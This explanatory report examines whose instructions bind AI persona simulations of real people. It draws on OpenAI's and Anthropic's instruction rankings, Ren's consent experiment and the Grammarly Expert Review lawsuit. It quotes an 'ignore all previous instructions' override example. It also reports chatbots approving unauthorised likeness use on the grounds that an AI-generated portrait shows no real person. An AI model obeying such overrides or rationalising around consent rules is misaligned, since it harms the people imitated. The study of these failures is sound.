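# Whose instructions govern an AI that imitates a real person

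## The parties to a persona simulation and how their instructions reach it

A persona simulation is an AI system set up to answer, write, sound or look like a specific real person. Companies sell simulations of dead relatives, performers license copies of their voices, and fans build chatbots of celebrities. Most of the chatbots run on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what follows the text it is given. Several people and companies may influence what a simulation produces, and they often want different things.

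Suppose a retired bus driver, Martin, dies and leaves a will that allows his family to keep a chatbot that tells stories from his life, but forbids it to give anyone advice. His daughter Ruth sets one up with a commercial service, using his text messages. A year later she asks it whether she should sell his house, and the chatbot faces three conflicting instructions. Ruth wants a yes or a no, in her father's manner. Martin's will requires the chatbot to decline while still speaking as him. The company's rules require it to stop speaking as Martin, state that it is an AI and suggest a financial adviser.

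### Who is involved

Six parties come up again and again in disputes of this kind.

- The imitated person is the individual, living or dead, whom the system speaks, writes or appears as. Whatever that person put down about being imitated, in a will, a contract, a product setting or a statement, makes up their recorded wishes.
- The maker sets up the particular simulation: the imitated person, a relative, a fan or a company.
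- The user converses with the simulation or requests output from it.
- The service provider offers it to users, often on another company's model.
- The model developer trains that underlying model and sets its general rules.
- The estate consists of the heirs, executors or companies that hold a dead person's rights.

One person can hold several of these roles. Ruth is both maker and user, and if Martin named her as his executor, she also represents the estate. She would then be the person best placed to enforce his ban on advice, even though she is the one asking for advice.

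Morris and Brubaker (2024), in *Generative Ghosts*, sort simulations of the dead by who created or authorised them. A first-party simulation is created by the person it represents. A third-party simulation is created by family or friends, by employers or estates with a financial tie, or by strangers, with or without that person's authorisation. Ruth's chatbot is an authorised third-party simulation, but that category doesn't distinguish the stories, which Martin authorised, from the advice, which he didn't.

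The same paper also covers living people. A busy professional might have an AI copy answer low-priority emails in her style, and the copy could stay in service after she dies. Her settings would remain, but she could no longer adjust them or correct the copy.

### Four ways to build a simulation

Where a party's instructions enter depends on how the maker built the thing. There are four common methods, and many products combine them.

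The simplest method is a written prompt. The maker or the provider describes who Martin was, how he talked and what he cared about. The provider's software places this description, which developers call a system prompt, before every conversation, where the user does not see it. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant way of giving a model a persona, since it needs no extra training and works at once. The description can be very long. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people and gave a model each person's entire transcript. The model reproduced their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire, with 85% accuracy.

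The provider puts its own rules in the same hidden text. Martin's ban on advice also goes there if Ruth copies it into the set-up form and the provider passes it on. Her question about the house arrives later as an ordinary message. The model receives all of this as one long text, and model developers train their models to give some parts priority over others.

A prompt's effect can also weaken over a long conversation. Lin and colleagues note that models drift in tone, contradict their earlier statements and drop out of the role. The studies they draw on examined personality and consistency, and did not test whether a model kept to a dead man's restrictions. Still, a restriction in the prompt is more text of the same kind, so its effect may well weaken in the same way.

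Retrieval adds the person's own records to the prompt. Ruth uploads Martin's messages and letters, and software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When she asks a question, the software converts that too, finds the passages with the closest numbers and pastes them into the prompt. Whoever chooses the records therefore strongly influences how the simulated Martin behaves. But the records are an unreliable place to put a rule. If the ban on advice appears in one letter among thousands, a question about selling a house may not resemble that letter closely enough for the software to retrieve it. Even if the software does retrieve it, the model may treat it as another sample of Martin's writing rather than as an instruction.

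A stricter design limits the chatbot to its subject's own words. Morris and Brubaker describe one that the futurist Ray Kurzweil made of his late father, Fred, which replies only with exact quotations from what Fred left behind. Users can't prompt it to give a new opinion, though an old quotation can still mislead when it is used to answer a new question.

In the third method, fine-tuning, the maker trains the model further on the person's writing. This shifts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, towards that way of writing. Eugenia Kuyda trained a neural network on text messages from her friend Roman after he died in an accident. *MemoryForge* (2026), a paper on equipping models with a lifetime of memories, says that training is expensive, ruled out on closed models that outsiders reach only through a company's interface, and impractical for a persona that needs frequent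 revision.

How easily a letter can be removed matters a good deal for consent. Ruth can delete a letter from a retrieval archive in a minute. Once a model has been trained on the letter, its influence is somewhere in the weights, and to be sure of removing it, she would have to retrain without the letter or discard the trained version.

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how closely these methods reproduce a person, using one volunteer's private messages, more than 72,000 of them over about ten years. The volunteer and five versions of a simulation answered the same 60 questions, half of them everyday chat and half about personal opinions. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years, and five strangers who had only a basic profile, then ranked the answers by how plausibly they came from the volunteer.

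The friends ranked the real person's answer first more often than any simulated one. The strangers did not, and they significantly preferred one simulation to the real person. That simulation used stored memories without any training. Among the friends, the versions that combined training with retrieval or memory did best. Training mainly helped with everyday chat, where brevity and phrasing matter, while retrieval and memory helped more with opinions. For example, when asked to choose between big cities and slower small ones, the volunteer picked big cities. The version with only training said both had their appeal and asked the question back.

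The test covered only one person and used a model that is small by current standards, so a better model might fool the friends as well. The difference between the two groups of judges matters more here, because a provider's staff are strangers to Martin. If his simulation starts saying things he would never have said, only people who knew him could notice, which in this case means Ruth.

Guo and colleagues also varied how far back the records went. Automatic measures of similarity improved as they included records from up to about eight years back, then levelled off and declined slightly, perhaps because the oldest messages were out of date. Unless Martin left instructions, the maker therefore has to decide whether the family will talk to a simulation of him at sixty or at seventy-five.

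The fourth method is to clone a person's voice or face. A company trains a speech model on recordings, or a video model on footage, and the clone delivers whatever text it is given. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) cites the Chinese company SenseTime, which used a digital clone of its founder, Tang Xiao'ou, to deliver a speech months after his death. The words can come from a script or from a language model, in which case the prompt, the archive and the training matter as before. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) reports a warning about scripts from Kathleen Coleman, a classicist at Harvard, that the living writer has total control over what the avatar says, however sure that writer is of what the dead person would have said. A performer can set terms in a contract before recording. To keep to them, the provider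 has to check each text before the clone delivers it or restrict who may use the clone.

Ruth types into the conversation, the provider edits the hidden prompt, and the model developer can retrain the model or withdraw it, as OpenAI did for a time with Project December, a service for simulating the dead. Martin can do none of this. His clause has effect only if somebody copies it into the prompt, builds it into the design, or holds the provider to it from outside. Often the service has nowhere to enter it. *Ethical dilemmas and the reconstruction of subjectivity in digital mourning*, a study of bereaved relatives of cancer patients, notes that most platforms have no mechanism for obtaining consent before death. Martin would have had more control if he had made the simulation himself, since a person who puts one into use while alive can adjust how it behaves. Even then, whoever controls the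 account after his death may be able to reverse his changes.

### Three kinds of wish

People who leave instructions about being imitated want different things, and the instructions fail in different ways.

Some people want no simulation of themselves at all. In 2023 three legal scholars, Marisa McVey, Edina Harbinja and Lilian Edwards, proposed a "Do not bot me" clause for wills and contracts, and a worldwide searchable database of such requests. The Law Society of Scotland's *Academics propose anti-"ghostbot" clauses for wills* (2023) describes the plan. The database may be more useful than the clause, because a provider cannot consult a will it has never seen. A specialist quoted in Ars Technica's *How to draft a will to avoid becoming an AI ghost* says a will can also forbid the executor to give texts, recordings or images to AI tools, though she had not yet seen a will written to prevent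 AI resurrection. Such a clause binds the executor but does little to stop a cousin who has ten years of Martin's messages on his own phone.

Haneman (2025), a legal scholar, proposes a right to delete the source data, in preference to letting people control the resulting simulation through a will. That right would suit a person who wants no simulation, if it covered the data on the cousin's phone. It would suit Martin less well, because he wanted the stories kept. A refusal has to take effect before a simulation exists, because once a chatbot of someone who refused is answering questions, the only instruction in its prompt that could honour the refusal is one to shut down.

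Others, like Martin, accept imitation within limits, which may restrict the audience, subjects, period or material. Spitale and Germani hold that an acceptable simulation should begin with the person's informed decision about its "form and scope", much as with an advance directive for medical care. A provider can easily apply an end date or a list of permitted users, but a ban on advice takes judgement. If Ruth asks how her parents came to sell their first house, and the chatbot tells her the story and its moral, it is hard to say whether it has given her advice.

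A third wish is for the simulation to say or do something in particular, such as send a greeting on each grandchild's birthday or keep answering business letters. This wish fails if nobody acts on it, because somebody must keep the service running and pay for it, and the grandchildren must be willing to receive the greetings. Spitale and Germani would leave little room for such requests, since they want simulations to have minimal capacity to act on their own and want surviving users to opt in.

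Many people leave no wishes about whether an AI may imitate them. Those who died decades ago could hardly have foreseen the question, and their silence is neither refusal nor permission.

### Consent and the right of publicity

Consent is the imitated person's permission for the simulation, given with an understanding of what it will be. Spitale and Germani distinguish between explicit consent, surrogate consent (given by relatives or legal proxies on the person's behalf) and no consent. The scope of consent is the uses, audiences and periods it covers. In Spitale and Germani's example, a man may be content for his family to read his diary after his death but still object to an AI that uses the diary to generate new statements in his name.

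To revoke a permission is to withdraw or narrow it. A living person can do this, though a contract may limit when and how. The work needed to carry out the revocation depends on how the simulation was built. After the person dies, the law and the terms of the service determine whether an heir may revoke the permission or widen it.

The right of publicity is the right to control the commercial use of one's name, voice or likeness. *Digital Purgatory and the Rights of the Dead* classes it as a matter of state law in the United States, and the states differ. According to *A Right to Be Left Dead*, a person's claims to dignity and privacy generally end at death under US law, while some rights that resemble property survive. Louisiana allows legal action against unauthorised commercial use of a person's identity for fifty years after death. New York's right lasts forty years, and a separate New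 York rule covers realistic computer-generated performances by people who regularly act, sing, dance or play an instrument. According to ElderLawAnswers' *AI and the Digital Afterlife*, estates in states such as California and New York can license a likeness, refuse commercial uses and sue over unauthorised ones. In Europe, data protection law offers the dead little. A recital to the GDPR, the EU's main privacy regulation, excludes their data, and in the UK privacy and data protection rights do not pass to heirs.

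Newer laws often refer to a digital replica, a realistic computer-made version of someone's voice or appearance, though definitions vary. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 1 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2024) applies the term to videos, images and audio recordings that "realistically but falsely depict an individual", and recommends a federal law against knowingly distributing unauthorised ones. Ruth's chatbot only writes in Martin's manner, so a law limited to those media would not cover it.

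## How general-purpose models rank instructions when asked to speak as a real person

The model receives Martin's ban on advice, the provider's rules and Ruth's question about the house as text in one prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published guidance on whose instructions count when instructions conflict, and they train their models to follow it. Neither company includes Martin among those whose instructions count, so his wishes matter only if someone who is included adopts them, or if they happen to match a rule the company wrote for another reason.

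### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It centres on a "chain of command", which gives every instruction a level of authority. The company later explained in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it ranks instructions this way because those from OpenAI, developers and users can conflict.

OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a customer that builds a product on its models. In Ruth's case, the developer is the service provider, and OpenAI is the model developer. The October 2025 version has these levels, from highest to lowest:

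- **Root.** Only OpenAI can write these rules, and nothing in a conversation can override them. Most are prohibitions, on helping with catastrophic or physical harm, for example, or on breaking the law. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.
- **System.** These rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products or between groups of users, such as adults and children.
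- **Developer.** The service provider's instructions sit here, including the hidden description that sets up a persona. OpenAI gives providers wide latitude, on the theory that those who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors.
- **User.** This level covers requests from whoever is typing.
- **Guideline.** These are defaults that context alone can displace. A user who asks for a realistic pirate does not have to add that swearing is fine.
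- **No authority.** Quoted text, attached files, images, search results and the model's own earlier messages belong here. The model may use them as information but should not obey them.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two revisions since then, in December 2025 and August 2026. Both added guidance on teenagers, among other things, and neither summary mentions a change to this order.

Before answering, the model should identify every instruction that might apply. It should drop any that conflicts with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-ranked one, and any that a later message at the same level replaces. Then it should follow the rest.

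Playing a part does not change the ranking. OpenAI says that attempts to "confuse the assistant into role-playing a different persona" must not affect how the model interprets higher-level rules. A simulated Martin must therefore follow the same root rules as the plain assistant, including two that matter to bereaved users. The model may not engage a user in a relationship that undermines their ties with other people, and it should not affirm an ungrounded belief that might cause them distress. If Ruth came to believe that her father was literally answering her, the model should not confirm it, even if the provider had told it to stay in character.

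### Where Martin's ban would have to go

If the provider copies the ban from Ruth's set-up form into its own hidden instructions, the ban has developer authority and outranks her question. The closest example OpenAI gives is a maths tutor that has been instructed by its provider to offer hints and never the full solution. If a pupil tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, the model should keep giving hints. A simulated Martin should likewise keep telling stories and decline to advise.

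If Ruth types her father's ban into the chat herself, it has only user authority. Her later question about the house has the same authority and is more recent, so it supersedes the ban. The model might first remind her of the ban, since OpenAI wants models to point out when a request seems to conflict with a user's longer-term goals, but it should then respect her decision.

A ban that appears only in the will she uploads, or in a letter that the software retrieves, has no authority by default. A higher instruction can give such text authority, but may do so only for certain purposes. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop pastes a customer's preferences into its instructions and tells the model to use them for style and to ignore anything that would change the substance of its answers. The preferences ask for a thank-you at the end of each reply and for free shipping on demand. The right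 reply thanks the customer and refuses the free shipping. A provider that pastes in Martin's letters so that the model can copy his manner is doing much the same thing, so the model should use his turns of phrase but need not follow his ban.

By default, the model should give information without definitive advice on legal, medical and financial matters, and should add a short disclaimer or suggest a professional. This would happen to help him, since it plausibly covers the sale of a house. But the provider can switch this default off, and it would not stop the chatbot from telling Ruth how to bring up her son.

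### Anthropic's ranking

In January 2026, Anthropic published what it calls a constitution for its Claude models. *Claude's new constitution*, the company's summary of the document, names three "principals": Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes principals as the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh. OpenAI calls operators "developers".

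Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, notes that Anthropic's own interests generally take precedence over those of operators and users. He credits the company with disclosing this, but objects that the section on its more specific guidelines is brief and abstract, gives only a few broad examples, and doesn't make clear how those guidelines rank against one another. OpenAI assigns a level to each rule, while Anthropic offers heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values. That makes it harder to predict from the document how Claude would treat a dead man's restriction. Claude might give it considerable weight as a matter of decency, but Martin could not point to a clause requiring it to do so.

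The man being imitated is not a principal, though he could have been one if he had set up the simulation himself. The busy professional whose AI copy answers her email is a principal for as long as she runs it. Both companies assign authority according to the position a message comes from, because the model generally cannot tell who is typing. OpenAI acknowledges that when a business connects to its models directly, the model cannot know whether there is an end user separate from the business. If the professional dies and her employer takes over the account, the employer's messages carry the same authority hers did.

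### How the rules protect someone without a rank

The imitated person gets only the protection that any third party gets. OpenAI's Model Spec has no section on impersonating real people, so this protection comes from rules that OpenAI wrote for other purposes and that carry different levels of authority.

The firmest rule concerns voice. When a model can generate speech, "it should only use the preset voice selected by the user or developer". This is a system rule, so neither a user nor a provider can have the model clone a voice in conversation. It applies even with consent, so ChatGPT would also refuse a singer who asked it to answer in her own voice. (Sora, OpenAI's video generator, instead let people set limits on the use of their own likeness.) The rule does not cover written imitation, which is what Ruth's chatbot does.

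The privacy rule has root authority. The model must refuse requests for "private or sensitive information about people", including details that anyone could find on the web, though it may give what is generally public about a public figure. A model speaking as a mayor could give her office number but not her mobile number. The rule is looser for material that the user supplies. The model may summarise, translate or reformat it even if it is sensitive, and should assume that the user has the right to provide it, because the model will often lack the context to judge. It is unclear how far that assumption extends to composing new messages in someone's name, which goes well beyond reformatting. But it suggests that the model will ask few questions about whether a cousin who uploads ten years of Martin's texts has the right to do so.

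Other protections are weaker. By default, the model should not verbally abuse individuals or mislead anyone, including third parties. Both defaults have only user-level authority, so an explicit instruction from the user can override them unless a higher-level rule forbids the result.

Martin's own preferences could affect how the model interprets an ambiguous request, but they cannot override a clear one. OpenAI wants the model to consider the likely preferences of everyone with a stake, including third parties, "to guide its interpretation of instructions". If Ruth asks an ambiguous question, Martin's known dislike of giving advice may lead the model to tell a story instead.

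Legal limits have a firmer basis, because a system rule requires the model to stay within those that apply, and a right of publicity might be one. But a root rule forbids the model to adopt goals of its own, such as "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". A model that has read Martin's will may mention the ban to Ruth, but it should not take on the job of enforcing it.

OpenAI also has usage policies, which bind its customers. It relies on them for harms that depend on "how content is used after it is generated", and can act against the accounts of customers who break them. OpenAI says the policies prohibit scams, political campaigning and some forms of intentional deception. Its terms of use separately forbid violating other people's rights. These rules tend to help an imitated person only after the output has circulated and somebody has traced it to an account.

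### A satire and a false endorsement

Senator Hale, a hypothetical living politician, has publicly asked people not to use AI to imitate her. A user wants a mock speech in her voice for a comedy night, in which she declares war on potholes.

The root rules allow the speech, provided that it reveals nothing private, contains no hatred of a protected group and is not designed to manipulate the politics of a particular person or demographic. Under the system rule on voices, the model can write the speech but can read it aloud only in a stock voice, with some change of tone and pace. The developer of a homework app could forbid the speech entirely, but otherwise the user's request stands. The honesty default also allows the speech. When a user wants invented government statistics for a satirical article, the model should supply them, and OpenAI comments, "It's not lying if the user doesn't have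 a reasonable expectation of truth". Hale's public request does not affect any of this. If the model found it in a web search, it would be a search result, which has no authority.

The same user then asks for a statement in which Hale endorses a candidate for mayor, and says that he will post it as genuine. OpenAI's rule on political manipulation covers only messages aimed at specific people or groups, so it does not prohibit this request, and OpenAI allows a persuasive speech for a candidate when the audience is general. The honesty default protects third parties, but this user has explicitly asked for a falsehood, and OpenAI permits a good deal of falsehood on instruction. In one example, a provider instructs a chatbot named Fred to deflect questions about whether it runs on GPT-4, and the model should play along. However, OpenAI warns that misleading people with the model's output may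 breach the usage policies.

That leaves the root rule against facilitating illicit behaviour. OpenAI applies it to a user who wants to replicate a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and a forged endorsement is fairly similar. Because the user has said they intend to deceive, the model should probably refuse, at least where such a forgery is unlawful.

If he leaves out his plan and asks only for a statement from Senator Hale endorsing the candidate, the request could just as well come from her press office. OpenAI instructs the model to assume good intentions and never to ask about a user's purpose to decide whether to refuse, so it would probably write the statement. It might produce the same words it had just refused to write, and Hale would have been protected only if the user had revealed his plan.

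Under Anthropic's approach, the model would weigh the value of helping against the harm to Hale and the voters. It would probably write the satire and refuse the announced forgery. The bare request is difficult for Claude too, because weighing benefits and harms can't show it where the text will end up.

### How five systems treated a record of consent

These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and finding out how the models actually behave requires testing. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude in *Claude's Constitution*.

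For *Consent as Continuing Governance* (Ren, 2026), Ren put 1,014 requests to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi through their ordinary web interfaces in November 2026. Each request included a picture of Ren, who was the study's only subject and had consented, and appeared to come from the marketing team of an invented company. The team wanted the picture for either a printed conference programme or a skincare advertisement. Most requests also included a licence record, and Ren varied its contents.

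In the main task, the prompt included a rule that nobody may use a real person's likeness without that person's valid authorisation for the stated purpose at that time. The system had to allow the request, block it or ask for verification. In a separate task, Ren removed the rule and asked the system to write a brief for an image generator and a caption for the advertisement, with the licence record attached for reference.

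| Licence record | Approved, rule stated | Material written, no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Granted for this purpose | 60 of 60 | 15 of 15 |
| No record | 0 of 60 | 4 of 15 |
| Refused | 0 of 60 | 0 of 15 |
| Granted for another purpose only | 0 of 60 | 3 of 15 |
| Granted, then withdrawn | 0 of 60 | 0 of 15 |
| No record, but the team reports verbal permission | 0 of 60 | 5 of 15 |

With the rule in place, the systems approved every authorised request and none of the 300 unauthorised ones. Further runs with different wording, Chinese prompts and an edited photograph brought the number of unauthorised requests to 540, and the systems approved none of them. When the record was missing or rested on a verbal claim, ChatGPT asked for verification in 23 of 24 runs, while Gemini, Qwen and Kimi mostly blocked the request outright. Both responses prevent the use, but a request for verification leaves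 the company a way to get consent.

Without the rule, the systems fulfilled 12 of 75 unauthorised requests. ChatGPT fulfilled nine of these, each time adding a caveat about the licence. Ren remarks that a caveat on a finished advertising brief does not stop anyone from using it. Claude and Kimi fulfilled none of the unauthorised requests.

In the other 63 runs, nobody had told the systems to respect the record, but in most cases they did anyway. Where the person had refused or withdrawn permission, the systems complied with the request in none of 30 runs. The imitated person has no rank in the chain of command, but a refusal that the model can see appears to carry a lot of weight in practice, more than a literal reading of that ranking would suggest. Silence and hearsay carry less weight, which is unfortunate for the many people who leave no instructions.

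Ren then added a second record to some prompts, a provenance record describing where the picture came from. Provenance has no bearing on whether the person agreed. When the prompt stated the rule and no licence was on file, adding this record raised wrongful approvals from 0 of 29 runs to 5 of 30. When the record also named the marketing team as copyright holder of the image file, there were wrongful approvals in 8 of 30 runs.

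Those totals understate the effect, because half the runs used an ordinary photograph, with a record showing that it was taken by a camera, and produced no wrongful approvals. All 13 wrongful approvals came from runs with a portrait that ChatGPT had generated from the photograph, with a record that described it as AI-generated. For that portrait, approvals rose from 0 of 14 to 5 of 15, and to 8 of 15 with the copyright line. In all 13 cases, the system reasoned that the rule did not apply because an AI-generated image does not show a real person. In one, it concluded that "no real person's likeness authorization is required". But the portrait was recognisably of Ren, and the prompt referred to "the person shown in the attached image". Nine of the 13 answers that approved the use also listed its status as not authorised.

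The systems again almost always respected an explicit refusal. When a refusal was on file and the rule was stated, no system approved the use in 30 runs, regardless of where the picture came from. Without the rule, there was one approval in 30 runs.

Ren recommends that a likeness policy explicitly cover any depiction of an identifiable person, including AI-generated ones, and that reviewers determine whose likeness it is before considering where the image came from. New York's disclosure rule for "synthetic performers" in advertising, in force since June 2026, already makes a similar distinction by applying only to digital humans who are not recognisable as a real individual.

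The experiment shows that this error occurs but provides little evidence of how often. It used one person, one generated portrait and three runs for each combination of conditions. Ren alone decided the scores in the no-rule task, working from codes an AI agent had proposed, so the figure of 12 in 75 is less reliable than the results with the rule, where scoring only required reading a one-word decision. Ren also has a commercial project on licensed likenesses and ran the tests with an agent made by Anthropic, whose Claude was one of the systems tested.

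The gap is larger for persona simulations. The systems made single decisions about using a picture, and none had to speak as Ren for an hour while a user pressed for more. The rule, the licence record and the request also arrived together in one user message, so the systems never faced a conflict between a provider's rule and a user who wanted it broken. Ruth's question creates that conflict, which the chain of command exists to settle.

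### Five controls for continuing consent

Ren argues that permission should consist of conditions that apply to every later use, and proposes five controls, each with a test an outsider could run.

| Control | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Each use stays within the permitted purpose, channel, period and form | The system blocks a request outside the permission |
| Provenance | A record traces the material's origin and later changes | Adding that record leaves the decision on permission unchanged |
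| Attribution | AI origin and rights information accompany the output | The output carries the required label |
| Settlement | A record of use matches the agreed terms | Usage, price and payment agree |
| Revocation | The person can narrow or withdraw permission, with a defined effect | The system blocks requests made after the withdrawal |

The experiment covered scope, provenance and revocation. Attribution and settlement remain untested, and Ren presents the whole set as a design hypothesis.

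Settlement matters to a performer who is paid each time a company uses her voice, but hardly at all to Martin. He cares mainly about scope, which is harder to enforce for a chatbot than for an advertisement. A reviewer can check an advertisement once, before production, but any of the chatbot's replies to Ruth might stray into advice. Revocation works only while permission can still be changed. Shi and DiFranzo, whose work on AI resurrection Ren cites, object to treating permission as a property of the upload because that fixes authority at the moment of creation.

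Someone with rank must also put the controls into force, most obviously the service provider, which could instruct the model to follow whatever the licence record currently states. OpenAI's chain of command allows this, because a developer's instruction can give its own authority to an outside document. If the imitated person controls that document, she can withdraw a permission, and the model should then decline requests that the permission had covered. She would still have no rank of her own, and the arrangement would last only as long as the provider kept the instruction in place.

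## Grammarly's Expert Review: advice in the names of writers who had not agreed

A provider can use its control over a model's hidden instructions to protect someone who has no authority over the model. Superhuman, which owns the writing assistant Grammarly, used the same control to put the names of novelists, scholars and journalists on advice they had never given. It sold this feature, Expert Review, from August 2025 to March 2026, apparently without asking any of them. One of the journalists, Julia Angwin, has sued.

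### What customers saw

Expert Review came with Grammarly's paid plan, which cost $12 a month. The complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), which the lawyers Peter Romer-Friedman and David Berman filed for Julia Angwin, describes how the feature worked. When a customer opened a draft and clicked a button, Grammarly displayed the message "finding experts to review your piece", followed by "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and a short account of her career. Comments such as "Lead with personal stake" then appeared under her name beside particular passages. Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion "inspired" by her, and another button inserted sample text into the draft.

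According to *Grammarly's sloppelganger saga* (Bonifield, 2026), there was also a check mark next to the names, though nobody outside the company could say what it meant. Superhuman's help page advertised the feature with the names of Stephen King, Neil deGrasse Tyson and Carl Sagan, who died in 1996. The feminist author bell hooks, who died in 2021, also appeared, as did several recently deceased professors.

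Customers could not choose their reviewer. In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, the technology journalist Casey Newton describes submitting drafts, hoping to see himself listed as a reviewer, but getting other people instead. Kaitlyn Tiffany of The Atlantic, quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* (2026), pasted in her own articles and then fake ones, but she never appeared as a reviewer either. Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, told The Verge in the interview *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me* that the names came straight from popular language models. The software in effect prompted a model to name the person whose comments on a piece of writing would be most useful, and then to base the comments on that person's work.

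In the terms of OpenAI's chain of command, Superhuman was the developer, the customer was the user, and Angwin was a third party whose name the developer had told the model to supply. The chain of command did not require anyone to consult her.

The advice was bland. Newton submitted a colleague's report on a protest and got a comment in the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, recommending that it open with sensory imagery. Newton's own edit of the report had taken several rounds of discussion, partly about whether one protest could carry a larger story about the backlash to AI. Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief, found his name on a suggestion to add "emotional or stakes-based words" to a headline, and told Mehrotra that in more than 15 years of editing he had never said anything like that. Mehrotra agreed that the feature was bad, explaining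 that published articles show only the result of editing, so a model given only published articles can't recover what the editor did to them.

### Exposure, opt-out and withdrawal

Expert Review went largely unnoticed for about seven months. On 4 March 2026, Wired reported that the feature was using the names of dead professors, and The Verge then found that it included several Verge staff. When The Verge asked whether Superhuman had considered notifying these people, Alex Gay, a vice president at the company, replied that they appeared because their published works were "publicly available and widely cited".

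Superhuman first offered an opt-out, telling Newton on 9 March that experts could have their names removed by emailing a dedicated address. Two days later, after a week of bad press, it announced that it was disabling the feature, and Mehrotra apologised on LinkedIn. Angwin filed her suit the same day. Patel later suggested to Mehrotra that the lawsuit had prompted the shutdown. Mehrotra denied this, and Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) does place the announcement before the filing.

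Mehrotra has said that a product manager and a couple of engineers, in a company of about 1,500 people, built Expert Review and that hardly anyone used it. He has also said he wants to bring back something like it, with experts who choose to take part.

### The four claims

Angwin sued in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review used without consent. She estimates that this group includes at least hundreds of people. A court must certify such a group as a class before one person can represent it. She also proposes a subclass of New York residents and makes four claims.

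| Claim | What she has to show | What she could win |
|---|---|---|
| California common law | Superhuman used her identity to its own advantage, without consent, and injured her | Compensation, restitution and an injunction |
| California Civil Code, section 3344 | It knowingly used her name in a product, or to sell one, without prior consent | Actual damages or $750, whichever is greater, plus profits from the use |
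| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | It used a living person's name in the state for advertising or trade, without written consent | An injunction and damages, with extra damages if the use was knowing |
| Unjust enrichment, as an alternative | It gained at her expense, and fairness forbids it to keep the gain | Repayment of the revenue and profit |

Section 50 makes the unauthorised use a misdemeanour, and section 51 lets the person sue. Both are more than a century old, and Angwin has written that at least 25 states have similar statutes. The two sections apply only to living people, so the estates of Sagan and hooks would have to rely on other laws.

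Parts of Angwin's case should be easy to prove, since screenshots show her name in a paid product and Superhuman does not say that she agreed. Her New York claim is probably the strongest, because she does not have to show that Superhuman knew it was using her name or that any customer was fooled.

The California claims are weaker. Angwin lives in New York, and New York courts have generally applied the law of a person's home state to their right of publicity. She responds that Superhuman built the feature at its San Francisco headquarters and distributed it from there. Section 3344 also requires a knowing use. If a model picked the names separately for each draft, Superhuman could say it did not know that Angwin's was among them. But it designed the feature to display real people's names, which may be enough to show knowledge, and it could hardly claim not to know after the complaints arrived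 in March. The fourth claim, unjust enrichment, may add little because New York courts often treat it as already covered by sections 50 and 51.

The amount owed could be harder to establish than liability. At $750 each, 500 people would receive $375,000 in total, far below the $5 million that Angwin says is at stake. The rest would have to come from actual damages or from profits, and Superhuman will presumably argue that few people subscribed to Grammarly for a feature they barely used. Law360's *Spokeo Reaches $10M Settlement In Right Of Publicity Row* reports a preliminary deal in a comparable dispute, though a settlement does not bind other courts. Plaintiffs from nine states had objected that Spokeo used teaser profiles of them to sell subscriptions.

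Mehrotra said that Superhuman had logged the interactions but had not tagged them by name, and that he expected to have to produce records for the lawsuit. Until Superhuman produces those records, most of the people concerned cannot find out whether they belong to the class.

The case went to Judge John G. Koeltl. Law360's docket summary, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), listed no ruling as of June 2026. Superhuman calls the claims "without merit" and has so far argued its side mainly in the press.

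### Superhuman's defences

Mehrotra's main defence is that Expert Review attributed ideas to their sources and did not impersonate anyone. Writers want credit when others use their work, he told Patel, and nobody can give credit without using a name. He argued that if every attribution counted as a use of someone's name and likeness, journalists could not discuss him on a podcast.

The law partly supports this argument. Section 51 allows the use of an author's name in connection with works that the author has sold under that name, so a bookshop can put King's name in its window. A feature that quoted King's advice book for writers, *On Writing*, and linked to the page would have a good case. But Angwin's name appeared on sentences she did not write, about a draft she had not seen. Patel told Mehrotra, "You just made something up and put my name on it." Bonifield found that many of Expert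 Review's links were broken or led to unrelated articles, and that some led to archived copies of paywalled stories that contained no editing advice.

A second defence relies on the disclaimers. Superhuman stated that references to experts were "for informational purposes only" and implied no affiliation or endorsement. Mehrotra said that such notices appeared at the top and bottom of the panel, while Newton found the wording a few hundred words down a support page. J.W. Brewer, a Language Log reader, pointed out that "inspired by" is a conventional way to signal that a work is unauthorised. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that the company used scholars' names to make the feedback feel more credible, regardless of the disclaimers.

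Kaag has the stronger factual argument, but the dispute matters less than it seems because liability under sections 50 and 51 does not depend on whether customers were confused. A prominent disclaimer might reduce the damage to Angwin's reputation, and therefore the sum she could recover, but Grammarly would still need her written consent.

The remaining defence is free speech. Writing advice is expression, and the First Amendment protects much expression about real people, including expression sold for profit. New York courts broadly exempt the use of a name or picture in connection with matters of public interest. Angwin's own complaint cites *Finger v. Omni Publications* (1990), in which a magazine had illustrated an article on fertility research with a photograph of a couple and their six children, without permission. The family lost because the picture had a real relationship to a newsworthy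 subject. California courts instead ask whether a work adds enough new expression to be more than a reproduction of the celebrity, and Superhuman could argue that every comment was new.

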